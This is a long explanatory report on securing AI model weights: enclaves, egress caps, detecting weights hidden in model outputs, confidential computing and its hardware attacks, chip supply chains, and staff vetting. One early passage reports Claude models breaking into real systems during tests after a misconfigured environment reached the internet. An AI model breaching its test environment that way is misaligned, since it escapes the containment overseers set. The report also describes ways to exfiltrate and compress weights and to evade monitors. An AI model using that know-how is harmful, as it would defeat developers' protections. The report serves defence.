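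Allowlisting applies the same rule to programs, so a machine runs only those that someone has approved. Antivirus software instead looks for programs known to be harmful. NIST's catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues quote in the SL5 draft, calls allowlisting a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy". It suggests checking each program's hash or signature, so that malware can't run by using an approved program's name.

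A configuration mistake can undo these protections. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

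No weights leaked in these incidents, but the same mistake on a training cluster could expose them. The only good evidence that a network is closed is a failed attempt to get out, so the NIST control that the SL5 draft uses against exfiltration requires regular tests. For example, staff could put a one-terabyte dummy file on a training machine and try to send it to an outside server.

Even a perfect list of approved connections can't prevent all theft, because an attacker can send stolen data over those connections, for example by hiding pieces of the weights in log files.

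### Inside a weight enclave

The SL5 draft specifies two layers of isolation. The outer layer is the SL5 network, which the company uses to develop, train and internally run its models. It has no connection to outside networks. The network can span several offices and data centres, and traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose it.

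The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network that hold the weights and the few systems allowed to read them. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen there, as does interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a model do. Most other work, including work on less sensitive models, stays on the wider SL5 network. Experiments that AI models write and run also stay there, and Thiergart and colleagues confine them to machines with few privileges.

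Four rules set an enclave apart:

- Only signed code runs. Each program has to pass testing suited to a state-level attacker before anyone signs it.
- Nobody codes interactively. In an interactive session, an engineer types a command, looks at the result and types the next one. Anyone who can do this can run code that nobody has reviewed, which would defeat the signing rule.
- Each enclave sits in one building, with no direct network link to any other enclave.
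- Data leaves slowly. Hardware caps the outbound rate, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

To test the reference model on 1,000 physics questions, a researcher would write her script on the wider network and try it on a less sensitive model. After review and signing, the script would run inside the enclave, grade the answers there and send back a table of scores. The table might be a few kilobytes, while the full answers could be several megabytes.

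The signing rule depends on the review before signing to catch malicious code. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline signed and published version 1.107.0, which contained malware. An enclave that accepted a similar package would run the thief's code alongside the weights, and only the cap would prevent the thief from copying all of them.

### Using the size of the weights against the thief

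An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works because a model's weights are far larger than the text the model generates. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed restricting a model server's uploads to the minimum that customers need.

The time needed to steal the weights is the file size divided by the outbound rate. The reference model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so sending them out at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A thief can shorten this time by compressing the file first.

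| Outbound rate | Full file | Compressed tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 10 years | 1 year |

These times assume a single cap on all outgoing data. If a data centre has 10,000 servers and each may send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls all of them can send a different piece of the file from each and finish in 13 minutes. The caps on separate enclaves that hold the same model add up in the same way.

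The right cap depends on how long the developer needs to hold out. Ninety-three days is enough if security staff would find the intruder within a month. But a state's intruders may go unnoticed for much longer, so a developer that worries about states should plan for a theft that nobody detects, and make it slow enough that the model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it. Open-weight models trail released closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so a cap that makes the theft take a year would remove much of the benefit of stealing a released model. If the weights can be compressed tenfold, that cap is 25 kilobits per second.

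Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, which they set out in their guidance on control SC-7(10). An intruder with administrator rights can raise a software limit. A hardware limit could be a link whose electronics cannot send more than a fixed number of bits per second, whatever the software does. The cap therefore holds even if every monitoring system misses the theft. Few other security measures let a developer calculate in advance how much an undetected intruder can take.

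The draft tells developers to work out the cap from the size of the model and the attackers they expect. It gives no number itself and lists specific thresholds among its open questions.

### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer using egress limits. It introduced "preliminary" ones in May 2025 with ASL-3, its internal standard for protecting weights against most non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as the more experimental part of over 100 new controls. Security systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being detected.

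To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it reported that this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and it regarded the limits as a step towards that.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls, but said only that they made copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". By the end of August, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights.

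Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still included egress limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the limits may have undisclosed exceptions. It also didn't give a rate in any of these documents, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Both risk reports put attacks by capable states out of scope.

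### Customers need an open channel

Suppose the reference model generates a million tokens per second across all customers. At two bytes per token, its output takes up 16 megabits per second. If outbound traffic were capped at that rate, a thief could copy out the whole weight file in about six days, or in 14 hours if they compressed it tenfold.

A thief who used the entire channel would leave no room for customers' answers, and the developer would notice within minutes. A more patient thief would open ordinary accounts and have the compromised server hide a little data in each innocent-looking answer, a technique called steganography.

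Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled this kind of theft for a system roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of two bytes each. They assumed that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and that up to a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. At those upper limits, the theft would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut this to about six months. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days.

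They also assumed a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. For the text-only service, compression would then raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. The daily figure is a guess, and they held it constant even though heavier traffic should be easier to detect. The relative effects are more informative than the totals and suggest that compression and images matter at least as much as the number of accounts.

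### How far weights compress

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can accept one that performs badly and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much this repair helps by replacing groups of weights with entries from a short shared table and then retraining the model.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text in the model's original training.

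The results for larger models are less clear. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same exam fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when the model was compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, though its repair used only 50 million tokens. Brown and colleagues also found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model kept most of their precision at 0.1 bits per parameter. That would be 160-fold compression, but they did not fully evaluate whether the model still gave good answers.

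These ratios are measured from 16 bits per parameter, but the reference model already uses only 8. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter would shrink its file about sevenfold, and a thief limited to 1 megabit per second would need 13 days to steal it. Brown and colleagues consider 100-fold compression possible. If that worked on the reference model, its file would shrink 50-fold and the theft would take less than two days. Tenfold compression is therefore a sensible assumption for planning, but not a worst case.

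Developers can't do much to stop weights from being compressed. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, it became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The label survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. Investigators could use a watermark to identify which data centre a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't prevent theft.

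### Shrinking the answers too

Compression also helps the defender, because smaller answers allow a tighter cap on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers concisely, then compressed the result using another language model. This reduced the text to about 3 percent of its original size. They found no loss of quality in tests on coding and mathematics problems.

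English text averages about four characters per token, so sending a million tokens a second as plain text takes about 32 megabits per second. Three percent of that is about 1 megabit per second, and at that rate copying the full terabyte would again take about three months. The developer would pay for the extra computing, and customers would receive shorter answers, which would not suit those who wanted long text, such as a 2,000-word story.

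The same researchers tried a more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the stronger model. A developer could keep its best model in an enclave and let a weaker one outside write the replies. On easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only the stronger model could solve before, compared with 7 to 38 percent on harder benchmarks.

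Most of that improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On a school mathematics benchmark, it recovered 19.1 percent of such problems when it answered its own questions and 23.3 percent when the stronger model answered them. On a competition mathematics test, it did better answering its own questions than with the stronger model's answers. Ten bits can therefore transfer some of a strong model's ability, but much less than the headline figures suggest, and customers would rarely accept the result as a substitute for the strong model.

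### Checking answers for hidden data

The developer can also make it harder to hide stolen data in the model's answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then uses random numbers to pick one. If a seed fixes those random numbers, a second, trusted machine can repeat the calculation and check which token the server should have picked. A thief who hides data in the answers has to pick different tokens some of the time, and this check can reveal them.

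*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a trusted machine checks a model's answers for unexpected tokens, which could carry stolen data. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it because the trusted machine can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. But rounding differences sometimes lead uncompromised servers to pick an unexpected token when two candidates are almost tied, so a thief can hide data in these near-ties.

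On a model with 30 billion parameters, the system limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would slow a thief down at least 200-fold. Stealing the weights from the reference service would then take about three years instead of six days, or four months if the thief compressed the weights tenfold.

Deciding when to raise the alarm is difficult. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 system's rule for classifying tokens on streams of 250 answers. The 2025 work had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the test raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every attacker who did not know the seed.

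Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long as traffic resembles the honest traffic used to calibrate it. It caught every simulated attacker who lacked the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict themselves to near-ties, and some escaped detection. On one model, the method missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token over all 250 answers.

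If a thief could sustain that rate across all of the reference service's traffic, stealing the full file would take more than eight years, or ten months with tenfold compression. A longer test might also have caught the leak. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, which the service produces in less than a hundredth of a second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore concluded that leaks this slow could still carry small secrets.

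### When the weights are not much larger than the output

Thiergart and colleagues say their cap works only if the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the developer needs other controls.

Video quickly breaks the condition. Streaming AI-generated video to a thousand people at 5 megabits per second each requires a 5-gigabit-per-second channel, which could carry the reference model in 27 minutes. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the servers that produce images and sound, so that a tight limit can still apply to the language model's output. This doesn't help if the video generator is the model worth stealing.

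Limiting bandwidth also does less to protect small models. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes and would pass through the reference service's 16-megabit-per-second channel in 67 minutes. If a developer fits most of its best model's ability into a much smaller file, the new model is cheaper to run but has much less of the protection that size provides.

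Other secrets are small enough to get out despite the cap. A training recipe might fit on a few pages, and an encryption key is smaller still. The developer therefore has to keep encrypted copies of the weights, including backups, behind the cap too, or store the keys where even a compromised model server can't read them.

The draft proposes meeting the condition mainly by sending less data out of the enclave. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move inside. The model's intermediate reasoning can stay there, as can the raw results used to compute an average. The best model could even send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to weaker models on the wider network.

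At 25 kilobits per second, an enclave can release about 1,560 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of what the model writes is intermediate reasoning that stays inside the enclave, the model could write 15,600 tokens a second. That could support a good deal of internal research, but it is under 2 percent of what the public service produces.

### What isolation costs

Limiting outbound bandwidth may make it impractical to train across several sites, which a developer may want to do if it can't get enough electricity in one place. In a common method, each site trains on different data and the sites regularly combine their updates, which contain one number for every parameter. At one byte per number, each exchange for the reference model would be a terabyte and take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A gigabit link would reduce this to 2.2 hours, but an attacker could use it to copy the weights out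 just as fast.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The sites would train separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. Each drive would need protection in transit, and nobody knows how well models would learn with such infrequent exchanges. The researchers ask for evidence and better ideas, which is reasonable for a rule that could determine where a company builds its data centres.

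Debugging also slows down. When a training run fails, an engineer normally opens a session on the affected machine and tries one idea after another. Without interactive coding, each test has to go through review and signing first. If finding the fault takes eight attempts and each approval takes an hour, the cluster sits idle for eight hours. For a cluster that costs $1 million a day, that delay costs about $330,000.

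Developers can reduce the delay by preparing signed diagnostic tools in advance and by reproducing faults on a less sensitive model outside the enclave. Neither measure will help with an unanticipated fault that appears only at full scale. The developer will then be tempted to create an emergency exception, and an attacker could wait for that exception or cause a failure to trigger it.

The biggest limitation is that a network with no outside connection cannot serve the public. To sell the reference model, a company must put another copy of the weights on a system customers can reach, and a sensible thief will target that copy. The enclave gives a commercial model its full protection only before release, when the weights are furthest ahead of anything a thief could get elsewhere. A model the company keeps for its own research can stay inside for as long as it is useful.

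## Protecting weights while chips are using them

Encryption protects the weights on disk and on the network, but the chips need unencrypted weights to compute an answer. A server that answers customers therefore decrypts the weights when it loads them and keeps them readable for as long as the service runs.

On an ordinary server, the readable weights are stored in main memory and travel over internal wiring to the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that run the model. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that, with enough privileges, the host's operating system, another tenant of the same machine or someone with physical access could read them there.

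Confidential computing, which RAND calls for at SL4 and above, uses hardware to protect data from the host machine and its operator during computation. It runs the work in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The operator is a cloud company if the developer rents its servers. Otherwise, it is the developer's own administrators and any intruder who has taken over their accounts.

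### From power-on to an answer

Protection starts with a hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that all later checks depend on. In NVIDIA's GPUs, it includes a private key that the company fuses into the chip during manufacturing and that no software can read. With secure boot, the chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware (its built-in software) each time it starts, and refuses to run firmware without a valid signature. With attestation, a device cryptographically proves its identity and what software it is running.

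Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe how these pieces fit together. For the reference model, the process might be:

1. The server powers on. Each GPU checks its firmware and starts in confidential mode. The server's main processor (CPU) starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key the host never holds.
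2. The virtual machine and the GPUs agree on session keys, which encrypt everything that passes between them.
3. The CPU and the GPUs produce signed reports on their state. A verification service compares these with known-good values.
4. If the reports match, the developer's key server sends the virtual machine the key to the weights. A server with altered firmware gets nothing.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the file, encrypts it again with the session keys and passes it to the GPUs, which decrypt it in their own memory.
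6. A customer's question arrives encrypted, the GPUs compute the answer, and the answer leaves encrypted.

Only the last step repeats for every request. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so if an intruder compromises the server later, the weights are already on it. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft therefore calls for continuous attestation, with logs that reveal any tampering.

The weights in the GPU's own memory are not encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the hardware only controls which code may read this memory, because the chip reads the weights on every pass and encrypting them would slow it too much. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang tested an NVIDIA Blackwell B300 and also describe its memory as firewalled rather than encrypted, although *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) had said that the Blackwell generation would encrypt it.

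### Who the developer still has to trust

The developer has to trust NVIDIA, which creates the fused keys, signs the firmware and runs a verification service. Outsiders can't easily check this part of the system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied NVIDIA's H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, and found that most of the relevant components were closed. They had to infer what the chip's security processors do by intercepting messages to them and comparing the results with patents.

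The developer also has to trust Intel or AMD, because the confidential virtual machine depends on their CPUs and handles the weights before the GPUs do. Gu and colleagues concluded that compromising the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

The developer's own software is also a risk. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the developer approves a compromised package, such as one of the malicious versions of LiteLLM, every check will pass and the malware will run beside the weights.

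On the B300, software on the untrusted host also manages the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot yet use attestation to verify this software or the routes it sets up. Confidential computing does not protect availability, since an operator can always cut the power.

### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights by itself, even if an attacker controls the host, taps the links between chips or attacks the chip physically. Blackwell meets some of their requirements.

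| Requirement in the SL5 draft | NVIDIA Blackwell |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in identity key and attestation | Yes |
| The accelerator decides whether the host can read its memory | No, isolation depends on the CPU's protection |
| Encrypted links between chips | Yes, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine |
| Tamper protection wherever data is readable | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
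| Only signed code runs, including each operation in a workload | The GPU checks its firmware, but checks on other code depend on the CPU |
| No leaks through combinations of approved operations | No mechanism |

Commercial threat models generally exclude physical attacks, but NVIDIA's, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, includes "basic" ones, such as devices inserted to read traffic on the memory or the link to the GPU.

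Encrypted links between GPUs matter a great deal for a model as large as the reference model. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for a terabyte of weights. Eight Blackwell B200s have about 1.46 terabytes, so the model fits on one server, but the GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results to run it. Hopper GPUs send this traffic unencrypted.

NVIDIA's newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. StorageReview (2026) reports that confidential computing now covers the whole rack and encrypts every link in it. This removes the eight-GPU limit, but the CPUs are still part of the protected system, so the draft's main criticism of Blackwell probably applies to Rubin too. A training run on thousands of chips would also span many racks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which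 they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode.

### Leaving the host processor out

The draft's preferred example of an independent accelerator is *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research prototype from Huawei and ETH Zurich. It changes the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A so that users need to trust only the accelerator. The developer sets up an encryption key directly with the chip, and the host handles only encrypted files.

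When the host asks for an answer, the chip first cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model and the question. Then it checks the list of tasks the host has submitted, decrypts the weights in place and runs the model. It encrypts the answer before letting the host read that memory again. The chip must cut off access before decrypting, because otherwise it would briefly expose the weights.

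The task check prevents what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which a malicious host inserts an extra step that copies some of the weights into the space reserved for the answer. Copying is a normal operation, so checking each operation separately would allow it. In Ascend-CC, the developer computes a code from the exact sequence of programs the model uses, and the chip stops if the sequence it receives gives a different code.

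The protection slowed a model with 125 million parameters by 0.91 percent and one with 8 billion by 0.028 percent. But these models are far smaller than the reference model, and a single chip of this type cannot hold even a 70-billion-parameter model. Dhar and colleagues also left out side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through timing or power use. Inference repeats the same operations, but researchers who study a model's internals keep changing theirs, so the draft leaves open whether such checks are feasible for training and interpretability.

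Its alternative is to combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these programs cannot leak data, alone or together. A developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it would take more engineering work. For changes to the chips themselves, the draft urges developers to approach vendors while new chips are still being designed.

### What the protection costs

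Estimates of the slowdown vary widely:

| Test | Hardware | Loss of speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA, answering requests | B300 | 1 to 7.5 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | 1 to 3 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | B200 | 30 to 40 percent |
| Yin and Wang, answering requests | B300 | 13 to 27 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10 to 13 percent |

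Much of the variation comes from software. The GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode, but communication between the CPU and the GPU is slower. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test that imitated text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long as it did without protection when the program sent every command separately, but only 4 percent longer when it bundled the commands together.

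Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by changing how the loader moved data. Most of their results come from single runs, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact percentages. A developer with good engineers can probably protect its most exposed copy of the weights while adding only a few percent to the costs of serving customers.

Training loses more performance because the GPUs exchange much more data, all of which needs encrypting. On a cluster that costs $1 million a day, a 10 to 13 percent loss wastes $100,000 to $130,000 daily, before counting any loss from traffic between servers. Confidential mode also switches off the tools engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly, because those tools could leak information about the data. NVIDIA offers a separate development mode that turns them back on, so the developer has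 to make sure no server holding real weights uses it.

*AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to services that customers use. It calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial" and says most current work covers inference rather than training.

### A thousand-dollar attack

Three attacks in autumn 2025 showed how much confidential computing depends on physical security. Battering RAM and WireTap worked against servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail, disclosed weeks later, was the first to work against DDR5, which current servers use.

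*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The equipment cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts and simple tools, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

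The CPU always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same memory location, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully updated software, which let them forge attestation reports for any machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU work without protection.

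A thief could therefore attack a server he owns without entering the developer's building. If the developer's key server accepts any report that looks genuine, he can send it a forged one, receive the key and decrypt a stolen copy of the weights.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and Intel has said it cannot fix the memory encryption in current CPUs with an update. This leaves a gap in NVIDIA's promise to stop devices that read memory traffic, because NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to encrypt that memory.

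Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific CPUs that are known to be in secure places. A developer that owns its servers can record each processor's identity on delivery and program the key server to refuse all others. A developer that rents servers needs the cloud company's help to do this. Even a perfect list doesn't protect against someone who gains physical access to a listed server. The researchers also read a secret key directly out of a protected program, so the developer still has to guard the room. That attack is also a good reason to decrypt the weights only inside the accelerator, as Ascend-CC does.

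Attackers can exploit other flaws without attaching a device to the memory. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, that could let an attacker load malicious microcode. The timeline also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. Makers can fix some flaws with updates, so the key server should also refuse any machine whose attestation shows old firmware.

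### Chips that arrive already compromised

All these protections assume that the chip is what its maker designed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies it during manufacturing could install a hardware backdoor that bypasses every other safeguard. They ask chip makers to use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and integration. The developer's own duties cover the whole route from factory to server:

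- Approved suppliers: keep an inventory of direct suppliers, rank them by how critical their products are, and buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers.
- Subcontractors: write the same security requirements into contracts further down the chain, and look into suppliers' suppliers.
- Counterfeit checks: verify where components came from and examine their settings.
- Inspection: examine critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, for instance with X-rays and electrical tests.
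- Acceptance tests: on a sample of accelerators, confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Sampling works well for detecting a fault that affects a whole shipment, but poorly for finding a few altered chips. If an attacker has altered 20 of 10,000 accelerators, a random sample of 100 has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the developer would have to test roughly 1,400 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, that chip might pass the test, because a backdoor that waits for a secret signal behaves normally during testing.

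Buying accelerators from several makers mainly protects availability, since one maker's failure then cannot stop the whole service. But if the same weights run on chips from two makers, a backdoor in either chip exposes them. Paired encryption devices on a link are different, because one still protects the data if the other fails.

Few companies make accelerators that can train a frontier model, so the choice is narrow. Where the market limits diversity, the draft calls for compensating measures. Where the risk is unacceptable, it suggests custom development of critical components, which would be a very large project for an accelerator. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some parts, but private companies can use it only when working on government contracts.

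### A module that never releases the weights

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes building a new device, the secure weight module, rather than adding protection to general-purpose chips. The module would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have only a small set of functions fixed in hardware, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. In 2024, RAND recommended developing similar hardware.

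For the reference model, the developer would load the weights into memory that the chip can write only once. Questions and answers would use separate memory, connected by fixed paths that cannot carry weights out. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if it detected tampering. An intruder with full control of the surrounding server could still ask the model questions, but would have no command for copying the weights.

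Such a device would also be easier to check. Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in one of them can expose the weights. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that a much simpler chip has certain security properties, but such a proof is probably impractical for a modern GPU.

The agenda's experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and secure weight modules eighth, but put neither among their ten most cost-effective priorities. A complete module is probably several years away. Existing secure modules protect cryptographic keys with fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need to contain the equivalent of a full GPU. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. The agenda suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent. Engineers would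 also need a way to update firmware and diagnose faults without exposing the weights.

The proposed chip would run only finished models. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research would still need ordinary accelerators, so other copies of the weights would remain outside the module. The chip would mainly protect the copy used to serve customers, which a weight enclave cannot do.

An attacker who collected enough of the module's answers could still train another model to behave in much the same way. The agenda suggests returning less detailed outputs, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but says the problem remains unsolved for many uses.

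## Staff, contractors and buildings

Even with the best hardware, some people have power over the weights, including those who install the servers, review the code that runs in the enclave and hold the keys. A login system can check that an account has permission, but it can't detect whether the account's owner is taking money from a foreign intelligence service, or whether a stranger has followed her into the server room. Industrial security, the practices that contractors use to protect government secrets, deals with these risks.

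### Rules for classified work

Five of its measures matter most for an AI developer:

- Vetting: checks on a person's background, to find spies and people whom a spy could easily bribe or blackmail.
- Need to know: a vetted person sees only the secrets her job requires. This resembles least privilege, but it also covers conversations and paper.
- Compartments: separate groups with separate secrets, so that a spy on the data team learns nothing about the model's architecture.
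- Two-person control: a sensitive action needs the approval or presence of two authorised people, so one traitor can't act alone.
- Accredited rooms: staff do secret work only in rooms that an authority has inspected and approved.

In the United States, these practices grew out of contracts under which private companies built weapons and other secret equipment. Executive Order 12829 created the National Industrial Security Program in 1993 to give those companies a single set of rules. A company needs a government sponsor and a facility clearance before it can hold classified material. Government inspectors visit these companies, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its classified work.

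The US security clearance system relies on legal powers that companies don't have. Government investigators can consult police and intelligence files. Applicants fill in a long disclosure form, the SF-86, and lying on it is a federal crime. Leaking classified information can also lead to prison.

A frontier developer can imitate the government's security clearance process, but it lacks the legal powers that support it. Someone who lies to a private employer normally risks only losing the job. Federal law bars most private employers from giving routine lie detector tests, and a company generally can't reject refugees or recent permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law or government contract requires it. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the weights of a commercial model are legally a trade secret.

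### Five levels of staff

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues tries to match government clearances as closely as a private company can. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources it can lawfully use.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Added obligations |
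| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Accept dual approval, give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

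Most of the obligations are meant to expose recruitment by a foreign state. An intelligence officer might first approach a researcher by posing as a friendly investor or offering her paid consulting. If she has to report such contacts, security staff may notice that the same investor has approached three of her colleagues. A committed spy won't report anything, so these rules mainly help honest employees who don't yet realise they are being recruited.

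The company also repeats its checks, every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, because people's loyalties and debts change. NIST's catalogue says that some insider crimes follow a period of open resentment or conflict with colleagues. It suggests using personnel records to spot these signs, but warns that this raises privacy concerns.

False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its monitoring catches both but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Security staff then have 22 suspects, 20 of them innocent. This may be tolerable if a flag leads to a quiet conversation, but if it leads to suspension, researchers will soon stop admitting that they are unhappy or have relatives abroad.

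### Two people for one operation

Under the SL5 draft, the developer decides which operations need dual approval, with emphasis on those involving the weights or their encryption keys. At least one of the two approvers for a weight operation must be a SenL-5 custodian. Anthropic also requires two-party approval for access to weights, according to ai.rud.is.

The rule works only if two different people give the two approvals. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Requiring each approver to use a physical device in a guarded room would make this much harder.

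Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography. One suitable method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. Three custodians each receive one point on it: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two custodians can combine their points to work out the line and find the key, which is its value at x = 0. One point alone is useless, because a line can run through it from any possible key. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. Having a third custodian lets work continue when one is ill.

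Secret sharing protects the key only until two custodians combine their shares. After that, some machine holds the whole key, and the developer depends on that machine's security.

Two spies could also approve each other's requests. NIST recommends rotating approval duties to reduce this risk. If two of 50 custodians are spies and software picks each pair at random, it will pair the spies once in 1,225 operations on average, or about once every four months at ten operations a day. Random pairing prevents a spy from choosing an accomplice, but it doesn't rule out collusion over a long period, so limits on what an approved operation can do, such as the enclave's cap on outgoing data, still matter.

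### Rooms built to intelligence standards

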